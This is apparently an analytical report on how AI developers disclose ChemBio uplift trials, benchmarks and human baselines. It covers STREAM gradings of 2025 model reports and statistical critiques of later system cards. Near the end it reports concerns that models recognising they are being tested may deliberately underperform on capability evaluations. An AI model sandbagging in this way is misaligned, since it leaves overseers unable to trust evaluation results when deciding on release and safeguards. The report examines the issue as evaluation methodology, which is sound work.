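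**Dropouts.** A SPIRIT protocol sets out how the researchers will keep people in the trial and handle missing data. A CONSORT report gives the number of people in each group who were assigned, treated and analysed, along with losses and exclusions and the reasons for them. If five people in the invented control group had quit in the first week and the developer had counted only those who stayed, the control group's rate would rise from four out of 20 to four out of 15, and the uplift would fall from 1.5-fold to 1.1-fold.

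**Effect sizes.** CONSORT requires the result for each group and the estimated effect with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, it requires both the absolute and the relative effect. If the share of people who finish a task rises from 20% to 30%, or from 2% to 3%, the relative increase is 1.5-fold either way, but the first rise means ten more people finish in a group of 100 and the second means one more.

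Most of these requirements apply to AI trials without much change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that CONSORT and SPIRIT already have versions for medical AI, and recommends that researchers publish a completed checklist from one of them with their results. These versions assume that the treatment stays the same during the trial, which is doubtful for a chatbot.

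Limiting the trial to one primary outcome reduces the chance of a false alarm. If AI has no effect and a developer tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 0.05 level, at least one has a 40% chance of looking significant. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each outcome, but strict corrections can cause a trial to miss a real danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* sensibly recommends publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected results.

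STREAM includes preregistration in a different sense, in criterion 6(ii), which concerns the conclusion about risk. To meet the minimum, a report must state which results would have led to a higher risk rating. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer had registered those conditions, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that registered nothing can still earn full credit by saying so.

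Publishing a detailed plan for a ChemBio trial could reveal sensitive methods. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI safety institutes run a secure registry, with independent review of the plan before the trial starts. The developer could then prove when it finalized its plan without making the plan public.

### Human, AI and combined scores

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also proposes that system cards give the scores of people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI, along with the uplift ratio and confidence intervals. The uplift ratio is the score of people using the AI divided by the score of people alone. A second ratio, for synergy, divides the score of people using the AI by the higher of the other two scores.

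The AI-alone score is the most useful addition. On a written test, people might score 20%, people with AI 30%, and the AI alone 45%. The uplift ratio would be 1.5 (30/20), but the synergy ratio would be 0.67 (30/45), because people did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. A user who copied the model's answers would score 45%, so the 1.5-fold uplift understates how much the model could help someone. Readers couldn't see this from the first two scores alone. The proposal works less well for laboratory tasks, because a chatbot can't do the physical work and so has no score of its own.

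Current practice falls far short of this. Of the nine entries in the paper's table of public evaluations on harmful tasks, four give no sample size and only one has public data.

Ratios also have faults that make the separate scores necessary. If 30% of the control group succeeds, the uplift ratio can't exceed 3.3, however good the AI is. If only people with AI succeed, the ratio is infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats an infinite ratio as a sign that the AI has made a new capability possible, which warrants the highest level of scrutiny. This rule is unreliable in small trials. If one of 20 people succeeds with AI and none of 20 succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, but a control group of that size with a true success rate of 14% would have no successes about one time in twenty. Scrutiny may still be wise, but the report should show that the infinite ratio depends on one person's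 success.

The paper also sensibly recommends that developers use an equivalence test, rather than rely on the lack of a significant difference, to claim that their model gives no meaningful uplift. In an equivalence test, they decide in advance the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

### Reading a real trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues meets many of these requirements. They preregistered the trial and had independent adjudicators judge the results. They also registered their statistical analysis plan before they learned which participants were in which group, so they could not have chosen the planned analyses to favour one group.

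Of the 153 novices, only four with AI and five without it completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the primary outcome. Those are completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6%. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −9 to +6, using the same approximation as for the invented trial. The ratio is 0.8, with an interval of about 0.2 to 2.8. Both intervals are rough because so few people finished.

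Whether this is reassuring depends on the scale, so a developer that chooses the scale after seeing the data can choose the conclusion. The trial would support a claim of no meaningful uplift if the developer had decided in advance that only a rise of 10 points or more would matter, but not if it had decided that any doubling would matter, because the ratio could be nearly three.

The pooled estimate of about 1.4-fold describes success on a typical task rather than completion of the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues produced it in a post-hoc analysis. Pooling was reasonable because nine finishers provide very little information and the separate tasks provide more. But there are several defensible ways to pool tasks, and a researcher who has already seen the data may, even unintentionally, choose one that gives a more interesting result.

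Without labels, a model report could cite the same trial for opposite claims. One developer could write that fewer novices succeeded with AI than without it, and another that AI gave 1.4-fold uplift. Both would be quoting real numbers. Two labelled sentences would prevent this:

> "On the preregistered primary outcome, 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% without it completed the core tasks. In a post-hoc analysis that pooled the tasks, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62)."

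A reader can see from this that neither result is firm, and that the only positive one came from an unplanned analysis.

### Is statistical power the right goal?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* favors describing results over testing hypotheses, arguing that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. It recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at every stage, and gives observations of how people use the AI the same weight as the measured results.

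The argument comes from a study in which researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Everyone had two attempts. Some of the findings would not appear in any significance test. For example, users reported that the model's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

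The pilot's numbers show why description can't replace the other items, though. Its table of individual results supports three different uplift figures:

| Definition of success | With AI | Internet only | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3-fold |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3-fold |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5-fold |

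A developer could report whichever figure suited it unless it had named its primary outcome beforehand. None of the three figures is precise. For the first, the difference is 40 percentage points, with an interval of very roughly −15 to +95. The paper calls its results consistent with uplift, but they are also consistent with no uplift and with AI making people perform somewhat worse.

The paper suggests a rule of thumb instead of a power calculation: the size of the treatment group should be one divided by the probability that a malicious user would give up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group should have at least 100 people. The stated reason is that researchers want to observe uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. It's not clear why a user's chance of giving up should equal the frequency of uplift. Even if it does, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including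 at least one case of uplift, and reaching 95% would take about 300 people. A single success also wouldn't show that the AI caused it.

A developer has to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, even if the paper is right that regulators aren't waiting for a single yes-or-no answer. If the developer's policy contains a threshold such as 30 percentage points, the developer needs to know how likely the true effect is to exceed it.

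Random assignment spreads people's differences across the groups by chance, and a larger trial makes a serious imbalance less likely, so these differences are also a weaker objection than they seem. The main obstacle is practical, because a developer can seldom put 290 people in each group through weeks of laboratory work before a release. McCaslin and colleagues accept that small studies can still be valuable if developers don't overstate their conclusions.

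The dissenting paper recommends dividing the procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. This would help with both aims, because each participant would provide several results instead of one, giving researchers more to describe and more data to analyse. In a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, where only nine people finished the core sequence, most of the information has to come from such intermediate steps. Researchers would still need to name one primary outcome in advance and account for correlation between results from the same person.

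A developer that can recruit only 10 or 20 participants should therefore describe in detail what the participants did, report the number of successes in each group, and give an interval for any ratio it publishes. The interval doesn't require a hypothesis test, so even a researcher who rejects significance testing has no good reason to omit it.

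## How far did three model reports of spring 2025 meet STREAM?

In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti used STREAM to grade three model reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The reports cover three models that were at the frontier at the time, OpenAI's o3 (report released 16 April 2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). STREAM came out in August, after all three reports, so none of the developers had promised to follow it, and the grades show what they chose to disclose without it.

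### Which reports the study covers

To be graded, a report had to be public, contain information relevant to STREAM, and cover a model that was at the frontier when it was released. The developer also had to have voluntarily committed to testing its models for ChemBio risks. For practical reasons, Reed and colleagues graded only three reports and no more than one per company.

The third condition favours developers that disclose a lot. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model or had written too little about their ChemBio tests for a useful comparison. They would presumably have scored lower, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reports. Three reports from ten weeks also can't show how these companies usually report, let alone how they report now. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this. They have the impression that reports have become more detailed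 over time, but they give no figures.

The grades also left out uplift studies and red-teaming, because version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks. For example, the Claude Opus 4 report describes an uplift trial, but how well Anthropic reported it had no effect on the grades.

### How the analysts graded the reports

The study's key lists twelve ChemBio benchmarks or versions of benchmarks. Two analysts worked separately on most of the tests. They split each criterion into its elements, noted the text, table or figure in the model report that supplied each element, chose a grade and wrote a short reason for it. All three analysts then met to review every judgment. They settled most disagreements by discussion and a few by majority vote.

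The Gemini report got less scrutiny because the analysts lacked time. Only one made the first assessment, although all three discussed it at the meeting. People who see a colleague's grade before forming their own view may be inclined to accept it. A second independent reading would have been especially useful because the Gemini report did worst.

Reed and colleagues then sent each company's safety team a summary of the grades and reasons, and encouraged it to flag concerns or disagreements. The analysts considered the responses before finalising the grades. The main text doesn't report the companies' replies or how often the two analysts had agreed before they met. STREAM's criterion 2(iv-c) requires developers to disclose the level of agreement between people who grade a benchmark, and the same information would have helped readers of this study.

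All three analysts are among STREAM's eight authors. They know what each criterion was intended to cover, which helps where the wording is unclear. They also have an interest in the standard's success, and their study would have been a poor argument for adopting it if every report had passed easily or every criterion had proved unattainable. Reed and colleagues attached a spreadsheet with the detailed grades and reasons to the paper so that others could check their work. They concede that reasonable people could apply the same rubric and disagree. The best check would be for people who did not help write STREAM to grade the same three reports.

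### How many criteria the reports met

For each criterion, the analysts recorded the highest grade that any benchmark in any of the reports received, which they call the "Best Current Practice". Of 23 criteria (the most that can apply to one test), eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and no report met the other seven even partly.

An imaginary report that matched the best practice on every criterion would earn eight full points and eight half points, or 12 out of 23. Even this composite would fall well short of the full marks needed for independent scrutiny. The real reports did worse on each benchmark:

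| Report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Selected parts of LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 (the report's highest count) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test, and separately a test of proxy knowledge for weapons of mass destruction | 5 of 19 (the report's highest count) |

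LAB-Bench is a set of biology research tests from the organisation FutureHouse, and ProtocolQA is the part about laboratory protocols.

Two of the totals in the table, 20 and 23, were probably swapped. An open-ended test has to meet three more grading criteria than a multiple-choice test, so the total should be at least 22 for the open-ended version of ProtocolQA and at most 20 for the multiple-choice questions of LAB-Bench. If so, o3's count becomes 11 of 23 (48%) and Claude Opus 4's becomes 11 of 20 (55%), which would give Anthropic's report the higher share.

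The counts are also cruder than they look. Half a point counts as much as a full one, and stating the number of questions counts as much as describing how the developer got the best performance from the model. The analysts graded the five criteria on interpreting results only once per report, so any credit a report earned on them appears in the count for each of its benchmarks.

Some of the details missing from the reports are available in the benchmarks' own papers, which don't count towards the grade. Reed and colleagues consider these details, including the number of questions and the scores of human experts, easy to add because a developer only has to summarise them. Omitting them is much more serious for a private test, because readers can't find them elsewhere.

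### What all three reports left out

Reed and colleagues draw particular attention to three of the seven criteria that no report met.

One is the sample question, criterion 1(iii). (The study's text misnumbers a few criteria, so STREAM's table is the better place to check them.) Anthropic's report includes a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" and describes its subject only in general terms. From that description, a reader can't tell whether a model needs to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether a broad summary is enough or the answer needs fine technical detail. These abilities matter differently for risk.

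Developers may fear that a sample question would reveal something dangerous or end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well by remembering it. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can redact the sensitive parts, as OpenAI did in an earlier study, and that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole benchmark. Both replies are convincing, and preparing a redacted question would take little work.

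Full details of elicitation, criterion 3(iii), are harder to publish. Many reports give some basic information, but scores can change with the prompts, the supporting software and the computing power the model can use while answering, so a low score might reflect a weak model or a weak effort to test it. Developers may hold back details because they are commercially valuable or could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish what they can and use attestation for the rest. OpenAI has already given the US and UK government AI institutes early access to o3 for tests that included biological capabilities. Such access lets an institute run its own tests, but it doesn't show the public whether OpenAI's tests were thorough.

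The remaining omission is the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion (criterion 6(ii)). OpenAI (2025) concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold set in its safety policy for biological and chemical capability. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI uses indicative thresholds internally to judge such cases. Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark but doesn't state which combination of results would lead to a higher risk level. If a model passed three of six thresholds, for example, a reader wouldn't know whether Anthropic should have assigned the higher level.

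Developers may reasonably object that they prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and that such a judgment is hard to write down in advance. Reed and colleagues therefore ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk. The developer could revise this set later with an explanation. Even a rough list would make it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

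AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes a similar complaint in stronger terms. It objects that OpenAI describes its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats without explaining how it reached that view or what results would change it. It also argues that companies do too little to draw out their models' abilities and disclose too little for outsiders to judge how much this matters. This is an opinion piece that doesn't grade reports against a fixed list, but it identifies two of the same gaps, so they aren't just a product of STREAM's wording.

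### Human scores in the three reports

All three reports used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to help with problems in laboratory work. Only the o3 and Claude Opus 4 reports gave human scores for it (criterion 5(i-b)), and only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for the model's score (criterion 4(ii)). Each developer could have improved its report by including what a competitor had already reported.

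The totals in the table also suggest which tests had human baselines. STREAM applies 20 criteria to a multiple-choice test if the report includes a human baseline and 19 if it doesn't. The total for both Gemini tests is 19, so the analysts must have treated them as having no baseline. An open-ended test without a human baseline has 22 criteria, which is the total for o3's Long-form Biorisk Questions. So OpenAI seems to have given human scores for some of its tests but not others.

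The Gemini report compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with other Gemini models instead of with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than previous models on every test. This shows that Google DeepMind's models were improving, but not how close they were to expert level. The comparison would probably not earn credit under criterion 5(ii-b) either, because the older models did not score higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

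To show what readers were missing, Reed and colleagues redrew the report's chart with expert scores from three published sources, which required no new testing. On their reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Readers learn far more from this comparison than from a small gain over last year's model.

However, one of the six comparisons is unsound. Reed and colleagues note under their chart that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

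### The Virology Capabilities Test in two formats

OpenAI and Google DeepMind used a version of the test in which the model picks the one correct answer from several options. The test's designers at SecureBio recommend the harder all-or-nothing format, in which a question can have several correct statements.

The choice of format can change what a reader concludes about progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in the single-answer format, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

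Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its limit, so that a better model could no longer score higher. This can happen even at 59% if many of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have errors in the answer key. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, apparently in part for this reason.

Differences other than the format could also explain the result. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions, and it ran the test itself, so the prompts and settings may have differed too. It also gave no confidence intervals, so chance may have hidden a small difference. To isolate the effect of the format, someone would have to give both models the same questions in both formats under the same conditions.

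OpenAI did disclose that it had used the single-answer format, and it would be unfair to blame it for ignoring SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after the o3 report came out and which OpenAI may not have seen. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI explained very clearly its change of ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended. With a similar sentence on the virology test, OpenAI could have warned readers that the tie might reflect the test's limits.

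The mismatch is worse when the experts and the model took different formats. Suppose a question lists five statements, and an expert has an 80% chance of judging each one correctly. In the harder format, the expert has to judge all five correctly. If the judgments are independent, the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Now suppose exactly one of the five statements is correct and the same expert only has to pick it. The expert chooses at random among the statements that seem correct, or among all five if none does, and succeeds about 55% of the time. A model with the same knowledge would also score about 55%, and a chart that put its score next to the expert's 33% would show a 22-point lead despite their equal knowledge.

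Readers can't fix this by subtracting 22 points from every single-answer score, because the size of the effect depends on how many statements each question has and how much the person or model knows. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both had reported scores of 59% on OpenAI's test, but when SecureBio tested them properly, o1 scored 24 points lower and o3 only 15 points lower.

The virology comparison in the redrawn Gemini chart therefore can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than the experts, though it may have been. That leaves five usable comparisons out of six. SecureBio has since reported that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% on its test, higher than every expert who had taken it, but that result is for a later model and doesn't show how Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with the experts.

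A developer that follows Reed and colleagues' advice and copies expert scores from a benchmark's paper could easily make the same mistake. Before printing the scores together, it should check that the experts had the same questions, answer format and scoring rule as the model. If they didn't, the easiest fix is usually to rerun the model on the version the experts took. If that isn't possible, the developer should state how the tests differed beside the scores, so that readers who look only at the chart will see it.

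## How completely do system cards report baselines and uplift trials now?

Anthropic has published uplift trials for several of its models since May 2025, but its hardest decisions about ChemBio risk now depend on small exercises with experts.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic published this uplift trial in the biology part of the Claude Opus 4 system card. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the treatment group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic contracted the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, which supply people for work on AI models. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

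These facts show who had help, what the control group had instead, and that the trial concerns users who have got past the safeguards. Anthropic also explains why it chose this control group, arguing that researchers should compare AI with the most accessible alternative, the internet. The phrase "basic internet resources" leaves it unclear whether the control group could see AI-written answers, which search engines had begun to show by then.

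The groups were very small. Suppose each had nine people, and individual rubric scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups would then be about ±15 points. If the control group averaged 30% and the treatment group 50%, the uplift would be about 1.7-fold, with an interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.5. A trial of this size would detect a true gain of 15 points only about half the time.

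Grading the plans on a scale still made sense with so few people, because a yes-or-no outcome would have given even less information. If one of nine people had succeeded without AI, six of nine would have needed to succeed with it for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

Recruiting through companies that serve AI developers could raise the measured uplift, because contractors who are paid to test or train chatbots probably use them better than most people do. The Future of Life Institute's summary doesn't cover the participants' experience with AI or biology, their pay or training, or any checks on whether the control group used AI. Anthropic could not have followed McCaslin and colleagues' recommendation to report such details, because it was published three months after the card.

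In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had run a trial with 50 experts and 50 students in 2024, so its entry presumably refers to more recent models. Anthropic's trials attract more criticism than those of these developers partly because Anthropic publishes them, which lets outsiders identify weaknesses such as having nine people per group.

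### Later trials

Anthropic continued to run uplift trials for its next flagship models. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes one on virology, and the card for Claude Opus 4.6 has one that Anthropic calls a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has two.

The tasks changed between these trials, so a reader can't compare uplift on an acquisition plan with uplift on a creative biology task and conclude that one model is more dangerous than the other. To allow that comparison, Anthropic would have to repeat at least one task with similar participants and the same kind of control group.

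The virology trial for Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of outcome matters. hugobowne's summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives mean scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the highest result, labelled "agentic Mythos Preview", a 2.5-fold difference. But if the model scored 0.68 working alone, that difference does not measure uplift.

The trial's other outcome, the number of critical failures, is less alarming. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. If a single critical failure would ruin a plan, the average participant with the newer model would still have failed.

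But averages can hide the result that matters most for safety. Ten people who average 4.3 critical failures could include nine with almost five each and one with none. A developer worried about a single successful attacker should publish the number of participants whose plans had no critical failures, or the fewest failures in any plan. Readers would also need the control group's average to compare either model with an internet search.

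The card also has an unusually informative human baseline. On a task that involves predicting what a biological sequence does, hugobowne reports that Mythos Preview's average performance was above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists in machine learning and biology, but did not consistently reach the 90th. Readers learn more from these two percentiles than from an expert average, because they can see whether the model matches an ordinary specialist or one of the best.

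However, estimating a high percentile requires many participants. A random sample of 10 specialists has a 35% chance of including nobody from the top tenth of the profession (0.9¹⁰). With 30 specialists, the chance is about 4%. A developer that compares its model with the 90th percentile should therefore publish how many people it used to estimate that percentile.

### From novices to experts

Anthropic uses two capability levels for ChemBio risk. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

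Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, so another trial with novices would seldom change the risk rating, even if researchers ran and reported it perfectly. Many benchmarks no longer help set the rating either. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below expert baselines on public multiple-choice tests in early 2023, then rapidly passed them. A score above the expert average on such a test therefore no longer separates a model at CB-1 from one at CB-2.

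In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these doubts. The details of the expert evaluations matter more when the decision is this close, because a small error could change it.

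### What sixteen experts can show

For the system card of Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, Anthropic asked teams to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the main results. Of the 16 people who took part in each scenario, 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

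Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If a working day lasts eight hours and the teams used the full 16 hours, Mythos 5.2 made the work about 7.5 times as fast.

These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model. Someone who has just finished a task with AI has not tried it without AI, and a grader who reads the result can only guess how long the task would have taken without it. The experts who advised Hong and colleagues made a similar guess and were wrong. Even a few teams of similar experts working without the model would be a better comparison, particularly if the graders didn't know which teams had used it.

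The participants also worked in teams, and teammates share successes and frustrations, so their answers probably resemble one another. Sixteen people in four teams, for example, would provide less information than 16 people working alone. If the participants had answered independently, the 95% interval for the 81% figure would be about 54% to 96%, so the true interval is probably wider. A report on a team exercise should give the number of teams and each team's results.

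Anthropic based its conclusion more on the quality of the work than on its speed. No report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic also described persistent errors of judgment, such as overestimating the novelty of a minor variation. A model does not replace rare expertise by helping experts produce an unworkable plan in two days instead of 15.

Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had significant operational problems, which were not necessarily due to the model's abilities. Some came from the product's interface and the way the model used tools. This is good reporting, because readers learn that the same model might have scored higher with better software. The problems also make the low feasibility scores less reassuring, since a well-resourced attacker could spend months fixing them.

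### An outside review of Mythos 5.1

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* assesses how well Anthropic's evidence supports its risk rating. It addresses several of the same questions, though it doesn't grade the card criterion by criterion. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but they object to how heavily the conclusion depends on a few people's judgment.

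They write that the evaluations by people "may involve fewer than ten experts", including just three on chemical weapons. The word "may" suggests that the card does not state the total clearly, which would fall short of STREAM's most basic requirement for a human baseline.

Three experts can easily miss a serious danger. If 30% of qualified chemists would find that the model gave them substantial help, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of three randomly chosen chemists would find this. With ten chemists, the chance falls to about 3%. Readers can judge whether the three were exceptionally well qualified only from a description of their experience.

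The reviewers' second objection concerns a task on modelling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. They price a million tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour.

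The difference would be even larger based on those prices alone. Two hours at the lower wage cost $300 and three hours at the higher wage cost $750, which is six to 15 times $50. The reviewers don't show how they reached their lower estimate, although the cost of the graphics processor may partly explain why it is lower.

Money is a poor measure of fairness here, since nobody could read a million tokens in three hours. The threat model is a stronger argument for a larger token budget, because CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, and a team with $5,000 to spend on the task could give the model 100 times as many tokens. If the model's score would keep rising with more tokens, the published score understates the danger. The reviewers sensibly ask Anthropic to increase the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the limit.

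Anthropic did report the limits for both people and the model, which is why outsiders could make this criticism at all.

### What the cards disclose, item by item

Published accounts describe three of Anthropic's evaluations in enough detail to check some of the checklist items. The ratings in the table are this report's own, based on the published criteria. "Stated" means that an account quotes or summarises the item from the system card. "Open" means that the accounts don't show whether the system card includes the item.

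| Item | Claude Opus 4: acquisition plan | Mythos 5.1: RNA task | Mythos 5.2: expert teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Stated: 8–10 per group | Open | Stated: 16 per scenario |
| Qualifications | Open | Open | Open |
| Recruitment | Stated: through SepalAI and Mercor | Open | Open |
| Time | Stated: up to two days | Stated: two to three hours | Stated: 16 hours |
| Resources without the model | Stated: basic internet | Open | Open |
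| Control condition | Stated: internet only | Not applicable to a baseline | Open |
| Model access | Stated: safeguards removed | Stated: tool time, processor and token limit | Open |
| Incentives, uncertainty and preregistration | Open | Open | Open |

The time allowed is the only item these accounts confirm for all three evaluations. It is also among the easiest to report, since the organisers have to set it before anyone starts.

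### Results that would change the conclusion

None of the three reports graded in 2025 stated which results would have changed the risk rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, does so in part. According to its executive summary, Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. A reader can infer that a model without those weaknesses might receive the higher rating.

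It remains unclear how much improvement would trigger the threshold, a question thezvi raises even though he accepts Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. He doubts that the method would reveal a decisive advance before it happened, because each model is judged as a modest improvement on the last.

Anthropic could reduce this problem with one sentence, such as this invented one:

> "We would have treated the model as CB-2 if at least two teams had scored 6 out of 10 or more on feasibility, or if a control team had needed more than 20 working days to match the submissions."

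Readers of the next card could then check whether a model had crossed the threshold, even though experts might disagree with both numbers and Anthropic might later have good reasons to depart from them. Feasibility scores have never exceeded 3, so readers now have to guess whether the threshold is 4 or 9.

### Who checked the results

The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside organisation to assess its ChemBio capabilities or check its reasoning, although Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. The reviewers suggest letting an assessor see the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's risk reports. This resembles STREAM's attestation, but the assessor would also judge whether the evidence supports Anthropic's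 conclusion.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers, but a list of names doesn't show which risks each organisation examined. For example, the METR findings that thezvi quotes from the system card concern the model's ability to do AI research, so they don't independently support the decision on CB-2.

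OpenAI's newest flagship has a clearer public record of outside biological testing. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organization received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

SecureBio also specifies which versions it tested. All used the same underlying model, but their safeguards differed. One lacked the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse, one had no biological safeguards, and others had all the safeguards of the released product.

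An early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests on one of SecureBio's tests, while the versions with full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the early version's low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release, and put its full results, methods and limitations in a separate technical report. OpenAI would get no STREAM credit for details that appear only in that report. The report helps readers, but anyone judging the model on release day had to rely on OpenAI's account.

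### OpenAI's thresholds and scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess "High" biological capability from those used for "Critical", the next level up, and puts other informational tests in a third group. This helps readers see which tests bear on each risk rating and which are included for background.

According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capability. The tests for the Critical threshold therefore matter most to the conclusion, much as CB-2 tests do at Anthropic. thezvi reads the results as a slight decline on the High tests and a small net gain on the Critical tests.

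A slight decline could be due to chance, a change in the model's abilities or deliberate underperformance. thezvi raises the last possibility partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. SecureBio also found mixed changes rather than a clear advance in its separate tests, which makes an error in OpenAI's testing a less likely explanation. Underperformance is still possible because it could affect both sets of tests.

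Anthropic faces the same difficulty. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model. A better human baseline cannot correct a model's score if the model holds back. A developer that compares such a model with experts should report how often the model voiced this suspicion during the test and whether it scored lower when it did.

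### Which model a trial describes

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but an uplift trial could give quite different results for each. Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks, and Claude Opus 5 answers the blocked requests instead. A trial with Fable would therefore partly measure the help people get from Opus 5. A trial with Mythos would be more relevant to vetted users, or to someone who got past Fable's safeguards. If a developer wrote only that "participants used Claude 5.2", readers could not tell which of the two had been tested.

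Results for the restricted version can also go out of date even if the model's knowledge doesn't change. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust, but a trial with Fable 5.1 could understate how much legitimate-looking help people get from Fable 5.2.

Other developers have similar choices to explain. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which includes an assessment of chemical and biological capabilities, describes a model that can run as a single agent or as several agents together. Experts working alone may be a fair comparison for the single agent, while a team of experts might suit the group of agents better. Google published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on severe risks, including chemical and biological ones. A year later, according to TecAdmin's *November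 2026 AI Models* (2026), Google released three Gemini 4 models in nine days. No developer could complete a separate laboratory trial for each model at that pace.

A single trial can take longer than the time between releases. Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card on 22 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 48 days later. If an eight-week trial like that of Hong and colleagues had begun the day the card was published, it would still have had about a week to run when Mythos 5.2 was released. Developers will therefore often have to rely on trials of earlier models. When they do, their reports should explain why the result still applies to the new model.

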